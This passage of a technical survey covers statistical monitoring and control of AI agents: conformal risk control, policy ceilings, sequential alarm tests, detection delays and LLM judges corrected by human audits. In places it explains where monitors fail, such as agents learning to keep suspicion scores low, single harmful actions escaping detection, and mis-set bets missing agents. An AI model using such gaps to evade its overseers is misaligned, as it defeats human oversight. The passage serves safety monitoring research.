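A method can also control the average error too tightly. A perfectly calibrated method that is wrong 5% of the time would make about 50,000 errors in a million predictions, give or take 218 by chance. With γ = 0.005, adaptive conformal inference is never more than 191 errors away from 50,000. To stay that close, it must sometimes offset good or bad luck by making its prediction sets too narrow or too wide. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that if the gap between the average error and its target must shrink faster than 1/√T, every method loses accuracy at individual steps, even when the data never shift. A method can meet a looser requirement without learning the right threshold more slowly. Gui and colleagues achieve this by using ordinary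 conformal prediction and overriding it only when the long-run limit is about to be exceeded.

### Releasing only what has passed a test

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies models that keep learning after deployment. Its example is a hospital that updates a medical question-answering model every week. An automatic checker looks for errors in doses, contraindications and citations, and at most 5% of the answers released to users may fail the check.

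The quantity to control is selective risk, the share of released answers that fail. In Opoku and Banahene's hardest test, about 40% of accepted runs failed, although accepted failures made up only 5.5% of all runs.

Each answer gets a confidence score based on how often five attempts at the same question agree. For each of 15 score thresholds, the system bets against the null hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that the answers released under it would fail at a rate of α or more. The system withholds every answer until it has certified a threshold, then uses the loosest certified one. Most monitors described so far instead treat the agent's behavior as acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise.

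Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20% and the true rate is 5%. Under Khosravi and Huo's rule, the bet eventually multiplies the wealth by about 1.047 when an answer passes and 0.81 when it fails. This bet is fair at a failure rate of 20%. At 5%, the wealth typically reaches 300 after about 170 answers, which is enough for a certificate when a 5% chance of error is split across 15 thresholds.

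The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The system fixes the model and the score for each answer before it sees the result of the check.
- A looser threshold never has a lower failure rate. Khosravi and Huo calibrate the score on held-out data to achieve this.
- Thresholds that are safe stay safe, or get worse by no more than an allowance declared in advance.

The last assumption matters most when the shift is unknown. In the standard version, certificates are permanent, so if an update makes the model worse, the system keeps releasing answers based on old evidence. Another version cancels all certificates at fixed times. It then needs roughly 100 to 400 answers to regain them, and it still assumes that little changes between cancellations.

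Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the selective risk at every moment is at most

α + drift allowance + a term that shrinks roughly as √(log(1/δ) / N),

where N is the number of answers released so far. The last term is necessary because the selective risk is 100% if the first released answer fails. Even a standard bound for a single, fixed N would allow about 11 extra points after 100 releases and 3 after 1,000, with δ = 10% as in the experiments.

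A long-run average can be on target at step 20,000 even if the first 1,000 steps went very badly. The anytime bound also covers step 1,000, but with δ = 10% it has up to a 20% chance of failing at some point.

### How much shift did the tests contain?

The largest test used 480 streams, made by repeatedly shuffling the answers to eight fixed sets of questions. The model never changed, so this was more a test of repeated checking than of shift. Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded its limit, though it released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. Conformal risk control, calibrated once on past data, also stayed within the limit but released nothing in 26 combinations. The fixed-weight method of Barber and colleagues exceeded the limit on 142 of the 480 streams.

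Khosravi and Huo also tested another 160 streams with the questions in a deliberately difficult order, such as easy ones first. For the live test, they generated 10,300 new answers using five pairs, each consisting of a model and a question set, and fine-tuned each model after every 100 answers. The table gives the results for the reordered streams and for 80 replays of four live pairs.

| Method | Violations, 160 reordered streams | Released nothing, of 16 settings | Violations, 80 live replays | Lowest share released, live |
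|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 0 | 52% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 | 0 | 3% |
| Learn-then-test | 40 | 10 | 0 | 14% |
| Conformal factuality | 51 | 8 | 1 | 26% |
| Fixed weights | 99 | 0 | 13 | 80% |
| Strongly adaptive conformal prediction | 131 | 0 | 61 | 90% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 | 60 | 91% |

Three rules with no guarantee (a fixed threshold, informal tuning and releasing everything) exceeded the limit on 81 to 160 of the reordered streams. The two adaptive methods guarantee only a long-run average over all answers, so they were not designed to meet the standard used in the table.

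The abstract of *Conformal Selective Acting* describes the method as non-refusing in every setting, but the method released nothing in nine of the 16 reordered settings. Releasing nothing was probably right in the eight settings that had limits of 5% or 10% on medical exam questions, because no threshold had met those limits even when the questions were in random order.

The live test contained less drift than it seems to, because Khosravi and Huo replayed the answers in shuffled order, which mixed those from before and after each update. In the fifth live pair, a mathematics model with a limit of 40%, the loosest safe threshold became stricter after three of seven updates. They estimate the total deterioration at about 0.40, though some of this may be noise, since each estimate used only 100 problems. Under their theory, allowing for this deterioration would raise the limit from 40% to 80%,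 but they set the allowance to zero in the experiments.

In the hospital example, an early cluster of failures counts as a breach of contract, but the tests counted violations only after the first 500 released answers. After that point, the mathematics model's selective risk still peaked at 57.7% in one replay, which did not count as a violation because it was within the bound's extra margin. In another test, the system checked only 10% or 20% of answers to save money, and 6 of 20 runs exceeded the limit at each rate.

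An agent's actions are also harder to check than answers. The system normally checks withheld answers as well as released ones, because otherwise it could not certify a looser threshold. A checker can examine a medical answer before anyone reads it, but the effect of a command may be unknown until the command runs. The method is therefore better suited to work that can be tried safely first, such as a code change with good tests, than to payments or emails. It also covers only failures the checker can detect.

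| Method | Main assumption | Promise | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The cases with most weight resemble the new one | Each prediction's error rate is at most α plus a loss that depends on the shift | Slow drift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The outcome is known after every step | The average error approaches α on any sequence | Frequent errors that are easy to undo |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Safe thresholds stay safe, or worsen by a declared amount | With high probability, selective risk stays near or below α at all times | Outputs that can be checked before release |

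## What happens when alarms and guarantees change what the agent does next?

Alarms and guarantees change the data a team collects next, so a threshold or safety estimate based on those data can be wrong even if every calculation is right. The team can correct for this if it knows how likely the monitor was to stop each run and how likely the agent was to choose each action. If people or other agents also react, a guarantee needs a limit on how strongly they can react.

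### Runs that an alarm cuts short

Suppose a monitor stops every run whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold, with a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Out of 1,000 good runs, the monitor stops 50, and nobody learns that they would have ended well. The team then recalibrates on the 950 good runs that finished and chooses a threshold that 5% of them, 47 or 48 runs, exceed. The new threshold would stop these runs as well as the original 50, so the false alarm rate is now 9.75%. If the team keeps recalibrating this way, each time using only the latest completed runs, the rate after k recalibrations is 1 − 0.95^(k+1), which reaches 43% after ten.

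Reviewers can partly fix this by judging from the record whether a stopped run was going well. With their labels, the team can count how many good runs crossed the old threshold, which is enough to keep that threshold or choose a lower one. Raising it would require knowing how high those runs' scores would have climbed if the alarm had not stopped them.

A more complete remedy, where it is safe, is to let some randomly chosen flagged runs continue at a known rate, without telling the agent. If the rate is 10%, about five of the 50 good runs finish, and each counts as ten in the calibration set. This is weighted conformal prediction with weights of 1 and 10, so the limit on false alarms holds again if the runs are independent. The rate can be lower for more suspicious runs, as long as the team knows it and it is never zero.

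The estimates are now noisier because five runs represent 50. The estimated false alarm rate of the old threshold is typically off by about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if every run finished. Letting 10% of flagged runs continue also lets some bad runs through. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.8%, the monitor flagged 64 of the 80 bad runs. About six of those 64 would continue, reducing power from 80% to 72%. A company could accept this in a copy of the real environment, but not when the agent's next step is a payment.

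When an alarm stops a run, the team never sees how the run would have ended. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a learner sees the right answer only when it acts. The learner combines many simple rules and discards a rule only for mistakes it has observed. This gives a guarantee despite the missing answers, but the proof assumes that the same input always has the same right answer, which is rarely true of an agent's runs.

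*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers a system that receives outcomes for the cases it sends for labelling, but never for its own decisions. A monitor is in a similar position if reviewers read only the runs that set off an alarm, because nobody finds out about the failures it missed.

Completed runs are still the right calibration set for some purposes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee on average over all cases can fail badly for the cases that a data-dependent rule selects. Calibrating only on past cases that the same rule would have selected fixes this. A team predicting something about future completed runs, such as the chance of a hidden failure, should therefore calibrate on past completed runs. Completed runs alone are not the right set for the alarm threshold, which has to work for all runs.

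### Choosing the agent that looks safest

Guarantees also affect what happens next when a company uses them to choose which version of an agent to release. Suppose 20 versions each break a rule on 10% of their runs, and the company tests each on 100 runs. The version with the fewest violations will have an observed rate of about 4.8% on average, although it is no safer than the others. The same problem arises when versions must pass a test to be released. If all 20 are slightly over the allowed violation rate and each independent test has a 5% chance of passing a version by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

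In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues relate this to the "optimizer's curse" in decision theory. Choosing the option with the best estimate favours options whose estimates are too optimistic, even if each estimate is right on average. The problem can grow over several rounds, because an optimized agent moves towards actions with little data, for which estimates are less reliable.

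A fresh test of the chosen version removes the bias. Alternatively, the company can divide the permitted error among the versions, but this requires more testing. Showing with 95% confidence that one version's violation rate is below 10% takes 29 independent runs without a violation. If the company divides the 5% error equally among 20 versions, each version needs 57 such runs.

Training an agent on its monitor's scores can also make those scores less informative, because the agent may learn to keep them low without behaving any better.

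### A ceiling on the new agent's choices

Conformal Policy Control, described earlier, chooses the agent as part of the calibration. The safe policy it starts from can be an earlier release whose average loss is within the limit α. The optimized policy can be trained in any way, as long as the company can compute the probability of each action.

For each action, the method takes the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability. It then rescales these values so they sum to 1. A very low β reproduces the safe policy, and a very high β reproduces the optimized policy.

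In the earlier example, the new agent would use the command line on 60% of steps, compared with 20% for the old agent, and the file editor on the rest. Suppose the record contains 100 of the old agent's steps, and four of the 20 commands and four of the 80 edits were violations.

For each ceiling, the method reweights the past steps to match the capped policy, then adds an imaginary next step that breaks the rule and has the largest possible weight.

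| Ceiling β | Steps on the command line | True violation rate | Estimate with the imaginary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 33% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 14.0% | 16.5% |

The ceiling can rise to about 1.13 before the estimate reaches the 12% limit. At that ceiling, the agent uses the command line on 36% of steps and has a true violation rate of 10.4%. With 1,000 past steps in the same proportions, the imaginary step would count for less, so the ceiling could rise to 1.66, and the true violation rate would be 11.8%.

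The agent can stay under the ceiling by using rejection sampling. The system draws a proposed action from the optimized policy and accepts it with a probability of β times the safe policy's probability divided by the optimized policy's, capped at 1. At a ceiling of 1.13, the system accepts every edit and about 38% of commands, so each step takes an average of 1.6 proposals. When β is small, drawing proposals from the safe policy can be more efficient.

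This avoids the rescaling, which would be impossible for a language model because it would require summing the probabilities of every possible text. The company can also change the limit without retraining either policy. However, a rejected proposal must not affect the next one. If the agent reads that the system rejected its command and tries something else, as Claude Code does after a block, its next proposal no longer comes from the policy that the method calibrated.

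Prinster and colleagues contrast this with Seldonian algorithms, an older family of methods that return a solution only if there is enough evidence that it meets the user's constraints. A ceiling can instead make an otherwise unsafe policy usable.

The theorem bounds the average loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the ceiling when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 12%, B = 1 and an average change of 5%, the bound is 16.4%.

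The size of the extra term depends on the amount of data. In the example with 100 steps, one more violation among the 20 commands would lower the ceiling from 1.13 to 0.80, so the higher value is 40% above the lower one. With 1,000 steps, the difference would be only 6%. Most replacements would change the ceiling much less, because they would swap one clean step for another.

### Why the search starts with the safest setting

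Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. It can then choose the least cautious setting whose estimated risk is within the limit, because every more cautious setting would be at least as safe.

Many losses don't behave this way. Suppose a filter removes doubtful claims from a medical answer, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. An answer with four true claims and one false one has a loss of 20%. If a stricter filter removes two of the true claims, the loss rises to 33%.

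Policies raise a further difficulty because the ceiling changes how often the agent takes an action, but not the loss from that action. For example, a command that deletes the wrong file does so under any ceiling. The average loss can therefore rise as the ceiling tightens if the new agent avoids a mistake that the old one often made.

In such cases, the estimated risk can fall below the limit by chance at a less cautious setting, and the ordinary method may choose that setting. Generalized conformal risk control, which Prinster and colleagues introduce in the same paper, starts at the safest setting and stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. In their simulations with losses that both rose and fell, only the ordinary method exceeded its limits.

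Even this search can fail. Consider three cases whose losses at four settings are as follows, with a limit of 20% and a largest possible loss of 30%:

| Case | Boldest | Bold | Cautious | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Each of the three cases is equally likely to be the new one, and the other two are the calibration data. The method assumes a loss of 30% for the new case, so a setting passes if the two known losses add up to at most 30%. If A is the new case, every setting passes and the method selects the boldest. If B is new, it selects the bold setting, and if C is new, it selects the cautious one. The new case's loss is 30% each time, one and a half times the limit, because leaving a case out of the calibration data makes the method select the setting where that case has its highest loss.

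The guarantee therefore also requires that replacing one case changes the chosen setting only slightly, and that a small change in the setting changes any loss only slightly. If the average change in the setting is ε and a loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, the average loss is at most α + Kε. When K is known, a stricter target can bring the bound back to α.

K is a property of the outside world and is often unknown. Conformal Policy Control replaces it with a property of the agent's own probabilities. Raising the cap by 10% can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1.1 in either direction, so the cap provides the smoothness that the proof requires.

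### What the experiments tested

The medical experiment used generalized risk control to filter claims in answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now several generations old. Each claim was annotated by comparing it with reference answers. Over 25 random splits, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as both learn-then-test and a version of ordinary risk control adapted to such losses, and often many more. The experiment tested the search, but no agent changed its behaviour in response.

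The other experiments tested the ceiling in active learning, where a model chooses which records to learn from. The datasets covered robot arms, wing noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues artificially made some records off limits, favoring those likely to attract a model looking for uncertain cases. With a ceiling of 20%, the method controlled the rate of forbidden choices while the model's predictions improved. In some cases, they became more accurate than those of a model with no ceiling.

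The task in another test was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function with unknown forbidden regions. The method stayed well below a limit of 40%, while a standard search method exceeded it in all three versions tested. The sequence-design experiment described earlier was closer to a language agent, since a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols and then trained on the results. However, the limits that improved its search were very loose.

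An agent that can delete data needs a much stricter limit, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 past actions even before any reweighting.

These results also rely on estimated weights, which the theorem does not cover. The method treats past policies as a single mixture and uses a sample of proposals to estimate the largest weight the next action could have. A rare action with a much larger weight may not appear in that sample.

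The method also assumes that the situations the agent meets come from a fixed distribution. Within a long run, the agent's earlier actions determine its later situations, so the method is better suited to single answers, or to whole runs that each start afresh, than to individual steps. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average, so a company can use it to decide whether to deploy an agent, but not whether a particular command is safe.

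### Planning among people who react

If the surroundings react to the agent, knowing the agent's own probabilities is not enough for a guarantee. Suppose a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays out of a region around that path. The more closely past pedestrians followed the predictions, the smaller the region can be. But the car drives closer when the region is smaller, and pedestrians may then move differently.

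*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest guarantee for this situation. In each episode, the car repeats the same plan many times, and the method measures how far pedestrians stray from the prediction. Before changing the plan, the method enlarges the measured radius by the most that the change could alter the pedestrians' paths.

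The size of this allowance depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle with a number κ, which limits how far pedestrians' paths can change for each metre of change in the radius. If the current radius is r and the data support a smaller radius q, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

For example, suppose the radius is 2 metres, the data support 1 metre, and κ is 0.5. The next radius is then 1.33 metres. This reduction of 0.67 metres could change the pedestrians' paths by up to 0.33 metres, so the new radius includes an allowance of 0.33 metres above the 1 metre that the data support. Recalibrating without the allowance would reduce the radius to 1 metre at once.

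The guarantee limits, with a chosen confidence, the probability of a safety violation in each episode, including episodes before the plan has settled. It requires a starting radius known to be safe, a valid limit on how strongly others react, and a plan that satisfies the safety constraint at the new radius. The experiments targeted 90% safe runs with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one error can grow with the number of updates.

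In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the method reduced the radius from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 while the region still contained the pedestrian's path at the target rate. With recalibration but no allowance, coverage fell to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius settled. Coverage also fell to near zero for two methods that calibrated only once, because their data came from pedestrians who had faced a different plan.

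A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, was a weaker test of safety because all the methods avoided every collision. The other aircraft used learned collision avoidance and reacted little to changes in the plan. The new method reduced its radius from 8 metres to about 1 metre and made the most progress towards its goal. Its κ of 0.6 was low enough for the safety formula but too high for the proof that the radius settles, which requires a κ below one third.

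*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as surrounding agents respond to the planner, and gives conditions under which the process converges.

### How strong a reaction is too strong?

Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes what it predicts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, loosen a decision threshold in steps, starting from one that causes no loss. They accept a new threshold only if

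estimated risk + sampling allowance + τ × change in the threshold ≤ α,

where τ must be at least as large as the strength of the population's reaction. For example, suppose data collected under the old threshold suggest a risk of 6% at the new one, the sampling allowance is 1 point, τ is 0.5, and the threshold would move by 0.04. The total is 9%, which is acceptable under a limit of 10%. If τ is large enough, every threshold along the way meets the limit with high probability, not just the last one.

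Li and colleagues tested this on credit data with simulated applicants who changed their applications in response to the threshold. The risk stayed within the 30% limit when τ was large enough. For some values of τ below the one the theorem requires, the risk was also within the limit at the end of the process. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a team that underestimates the required τ might exceed the limit.

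In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study the equilibrium where retraining a model on the data it causes no longer changes the model. They measure how strongly the data react to the model with L, an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, the reaction is too strong for any method with a finite amount of data to guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every environment that meets this bound. A method may still do well in a particular environment, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

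When L, which measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, is below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes more data. Suppose publishing a forecast of θ for a default rate makes the true rate a + 0.9θ, so L is 0.9. The forecast is correct only when θ = a/(1 − 0.9), which is 50% if a is 5% and 60% if a is 6%. A one-point error in a therefore becomes a ten-point error in the forecast. The estimate of a has to be ten times as precise as it would be without the reaction, and that takes about 100 times as much data. In general, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about four times as much as no reaction.

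Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested their method on real credit records with simulated reactions. As the reactions grew stronger, the coverage of prediction sets calibrated on old data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining towards equilibrium and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but the prediction sets were wider.

None of these experiments involved a language agent reacting to a monitor. To apply the same theory, a team would need a limit on how much the agent's behaviour could change when the threshold moved. A model of motion can provide such a limit for a car and a pedestrian, but an agent that reads one refusal may switch to an entirely different plan. The team could compare the agent's behaviour under several thresholds in a test environment, though this would not rule out a larger reaction at an untested threshold.

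When an agent reacts too strongly to the monitor, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the reaction instead of collecting more data. A team could do this by hiding the scores and the threshold from the agent, but an agent that has to find a safer path after a block still needs to know that the monitor blocked it.

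## How long does detection take, and what goes undetected?

A monitor can meet its limit on false alarms and still catch a bad agent late or never. The delay depends mainly on how far the agent's behaviour is from what is acceptable. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it takes about 20 steps to catch an agent that is flagged on 30% of steps when the acceptable rate is 10%. If those rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, it takes about 2,300 steps.

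### The delay formula

The alarm sounds when the logarithm of the gambler's wealth has risen from 0 to log(1/α), which is about 3.0 when α is 5%. With the log-optimal bet, it rises at each step by an average of D, the relative entropy between the bad and the acceptable behaviour. The delay is therefore roughly

log(1/α) / D.

For a bad rate q and an acceptable rate p, D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If q is 30% and p is 10%, D is 0.154, and 3.0/0.154 is about 20.

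| Acceptable rate | Bad rate | Approximate delay in steps | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 20% | 67 | 13 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,400 | 170 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,300 | 7 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 23,000 | 7 |

Detecting a tripled violation rate takes six or seven violations, however rare violations are. That may be acceptable if a violation is a badly formatted file, but not if it is a deleted database. Smaller increases take many more violations to detect.

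Tightening the false alarm limit α adds comparatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from 5% to 0.65%, the value in the earlier base-rate example, raises the delay in the first row from 20 steps to 33.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can detect bad behaviour faster on average than this formula gives, if the test keeps its false alarm limit and is certain to catch the behaviour eventually. When the null hypothesis allows many kinds of acceptable behaviour, D refers to the kind that most resembles the bad behaviour. They also show that a test designed to catch any violation of a limit, however slight, takes longer by a factor of about log log(1/D) for some rates close to the limit. Both results assume independent observations from one distribution.

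The delay also varies widely between runs. For the agent with flags on 30% of steps, the average is about 22 steps, slightly more than the formula gives because the wealth usually overshoots 20. The monitor catches 28% of such agents within 9 steps, 62% within 20 and 80% within 31. If the bad run lasts only nine steps, 72% of them finish undetected. An agent that takes one seriously harmful action in an otherwise clean run is even harder to catch this way, because a single flag only triples the wealth. Such actions need a separate rule that blocks them immediately.

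### Betting on the wrong alternative

If the gambler bets on a rate r that differs from the true rate q, the average gain per step falls by the relative entropy between q and r. Guessing too high is riskier than guessing too low. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.3%. A bet on 0.2% takes about 2,800 steps to detect the excess, compared with about 2,300 for a bet on the true rate. A bet on 1% loses money on average at any true rate below 0.39%. A monitor designed to catch a tenfold increase would therefore miss at least 48% of agents with a threefold increase, however long it ran.

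Splitting the money equally among k bets avoids this, but the best bet then starts with only 1/k of the money, which delays detection by at most log(k)/D steps. In this example, using ten bets that include the right one would delay detection by at most 1,800 steps.

### Comparison with a single test at the end

A team that knows how long a run will last can often get more power from a test designed for that length. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations, where the null hypothesis is a mean of 0 and the true mean is 0.3. An ordinary test of all 100 observations detects the difference 91% of the time. A betting test detects it by the last observation 79% of the time if the gambler knows the true mean, and 47% if the gambler has to learn it.

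Koning and van Meer show that a sequential test can match the ordinary test's power at the planned end. After each observation, the monitor calculates the probability that the final test will reject the null hypothesis, assuming it is true. This probability starts at α and does not drift on average, so dividing it by α gives a test martingale. The martingale reaches 1/α when rejection becomes certain, but that may not happen until the last observation.

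The method is especially simple for flags. An ordinary test of 20 steps against a 10% limit rejects if there are at least five flags, and its false alarm rate is at most 4.3%. The monitor can raise the alarm as soon as the fifth flag appears. This test catches 76% of agents with a 30% flag rate, compared with 62% for the betting monitor over the same 20 steps. But it can't catch any more agents after step 20, while the betting monitor continues to catch them in longer runs.

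The team can also change the test partway through. Suppose the team has seen four flags by step 15 and then learns that the run will be much longer. A good agent would have at most a 41% chance of another flag in the five steps left in the test. The team can therefore replace the old test with a new one that has a permitted false alarm rate of 41%, and the overall false alarm rate stays within 4.3%.

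No choice of test can make up for having too few informative observations. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways for a language model to answer questions under time limits. The leading method varied between tasks, but the largest e-value was 3.675, well below the 20 needed at the 5% level. It rested on only three of 120 prompts, those where one method succeeded and the other failed. If the methods are equally good, each such prompt is equally likely to favor either one, so it can at most double the e-value, and three can raise it from 1 to at most 8.

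### Rare disasters

Before releasing an agent, a team wants evidence that the worst failures are rare. The null hypothesis is then that the agent is too dangerous, for example that its rate of such failures is at least 1 in 10,000.

The boldest bet is that no failure will occur. Each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − 0.0001), and a failure reduces it to zero. The wealth reaches 20 after n clean trials if

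(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 1/20,

which first happens at n = 29,956. The classical calculation asks how many clean trials would have a probability of at most 5% if the failure rate were 1 in 10,000, and this gives the same inequality. Since log 20 is almost exactly 3, the result is close to the "rule of three", by which n clean trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

The boldest bet, that the failure rate is zero, loses all the gambler's wealth at the first failure, and the gambler can't win it back. To survive failures, the gambler has to bet on a low failure rate instead. A bet on 1 in 100,000 loses 90% of the wealth with each failure, and winning this back takes about 25,600 more trials without a failure. The last column of the table shows a classical test with the number of allowed failures fixed in advance.

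| Failures | Bet on no failures | Bet on 1 in 100,000 | Bet on 1 in 20,000 | Classical test allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 | 59,900 | 30,000 |
| 1 | Never | 58,900 | 73,800 | 47,400 |
| 2 | Never | 84,500 | 87,600 | 63,000 |

Safe systems can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 clean trials is only 22%. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

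Typical safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 harmful prompts and asks whether a clean result can distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it provides very little evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful answer would be 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, which is stronger evidence but still weak. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would be only 7% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

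A clean test record also gives less assurance if the agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks with several stages, which evaluators test by starting the agent at each stage. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten tests at each one. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that bound for only 10 attempts, because the four successes no longer have to be consecutive. Ten attempts contain only 7 runs of four consecutive attempts, but 210 possible sets of four.

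This result assumes that the agent's chance of passing a stage in deployment is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption, and that limiting the average chance is not enough. Suppose an agent finds the right strategy in 10% of campaigns and then passes every stage. Tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each stage, suggesting a 1% chance of passing two stages in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

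### When a model judges the steps

All these figures assume a correct label for every step or trial. People can rarely check that many, so teams use language models as judges, and the judge's errors then become part of the null hypothesis. Suppose the limit on violations is m and the judge flags a share t of violations and a share f of clean steps. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that the corresponding limit on flags is

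f + (t − f)m.

If the judge flags 80% of violations and 5% of clean steps, a 10% limit on violations corresponds to a 12.5% limit on flags. A monitor that used 10% as the limit on flags would bet at favourable odds against an agent whose violation rate was exactly 10%.

Rare violations are hard to distinguish from the judge's errors. With the same judge, violation rates of 0.1% and 0.3% give flag rates of 5.075% and 5.225%. By the delay formula, telling these apart takes about 130,000 steps, compared with 2,300 with correct labels. It also requires a very precise estimate of how often the judge flags clean steps. If that rate is 5.2% instead of 5%, an agent with no violations has a higher flag rate than the 5.075% expected at a violation rate of 0.1%. Estimating the 5% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 190,000 clean steps checked by people. Having people check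 every step of the agent's work until the alarm would take far fewer human checks.

For more common failures, Feng, Shen and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjust the threshold to account for uncertainty in those estimates. In a comparison with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 25% limit on failures, all the practical methods had much less power than a test given the exact error rates.

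A correction of this kind also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on new trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents that suggests otherwise. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A monitor that relied on them could raise an alarm just because an agent had taken on longer tasks. In the paper's own partly simulated comparison of four agents, applying one correction to all of them left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points in their success rates and did not rank the agents correctly in any of 250 repetitions.

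The human labels must also cover trajectories the monitor flagged, because a team that checked only accepted ones would never see a false alarm. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from agent safety monitors were for safe trajectories. They warn that safe trajectories the monitor accepted do not represent the ones it wrongly flagged.

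### Correcting the judge with random audits

Random checks, described earlier, also remove the need to know the judge's error rates. The judge labels every step, and a person checks each step with a known probability π. A step that nobody checks counts as the judge's label. A checked step counts as

judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / π.

Dividing by the audit probability π makes up for unchecked steps, so the average equals the human label however bad the judge is. The audit probability can depend on the judge's suspicion and on everything seen so far, but the team must choose it before seeing the human label and never set it to zero.

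A judge that is wrong too often makes the counts noisier than using no judge. When the count uses the judge's labels directly, auditing adds variance equal to (1/π − 1) times the judge's error rate. Using no judge is equivalent to calling every step clean, which has an error rate equal to the violation rate. The judge in the example is wrong on about 5% of steps, so it lowers the variance when 10% of steps are violations but raises it when 0.1% are. When violations are rare, it is better to use the judge to choose which steps people check. If people check every flagged step and 10% of the others, and the count uses only their labels, the variance is about 2.5 times lower than if the same number of checks were spread evenly over all steps.

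In *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) apply the correction to each bet's payoff and prove that a test martingale or e-process remains valid. The audit probability has to be at least 1 − a/b to keep the wealth from becoming negative, where a and b are the bet's lowest and highest payoffs. For the bet that pays 7/9 or 3, this means checking at least 74% of steps. A team that checks only 10% has to bet more cautiously. Even with a perfect judge, catching the agent with a 30% violation rate would then take about 146 steps instead of 20, though people would check only about 15 of them instead of all 20.

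The savings in experiments so far are useful but moderate. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added judge labels to Podkopaev and Ramdas's loss tracking, using one human label and 15 judge labels at each step. They monitored a small question-answering model whose questions became harder at step 200, which pushed its average error above the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about step 450. The total permitted false alarm rate was 25%, and a stricter one would make these delays longer.

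Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, direct human audits towards cases where the human label is hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, they needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within a range of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. In a related setting, *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than its baselines.

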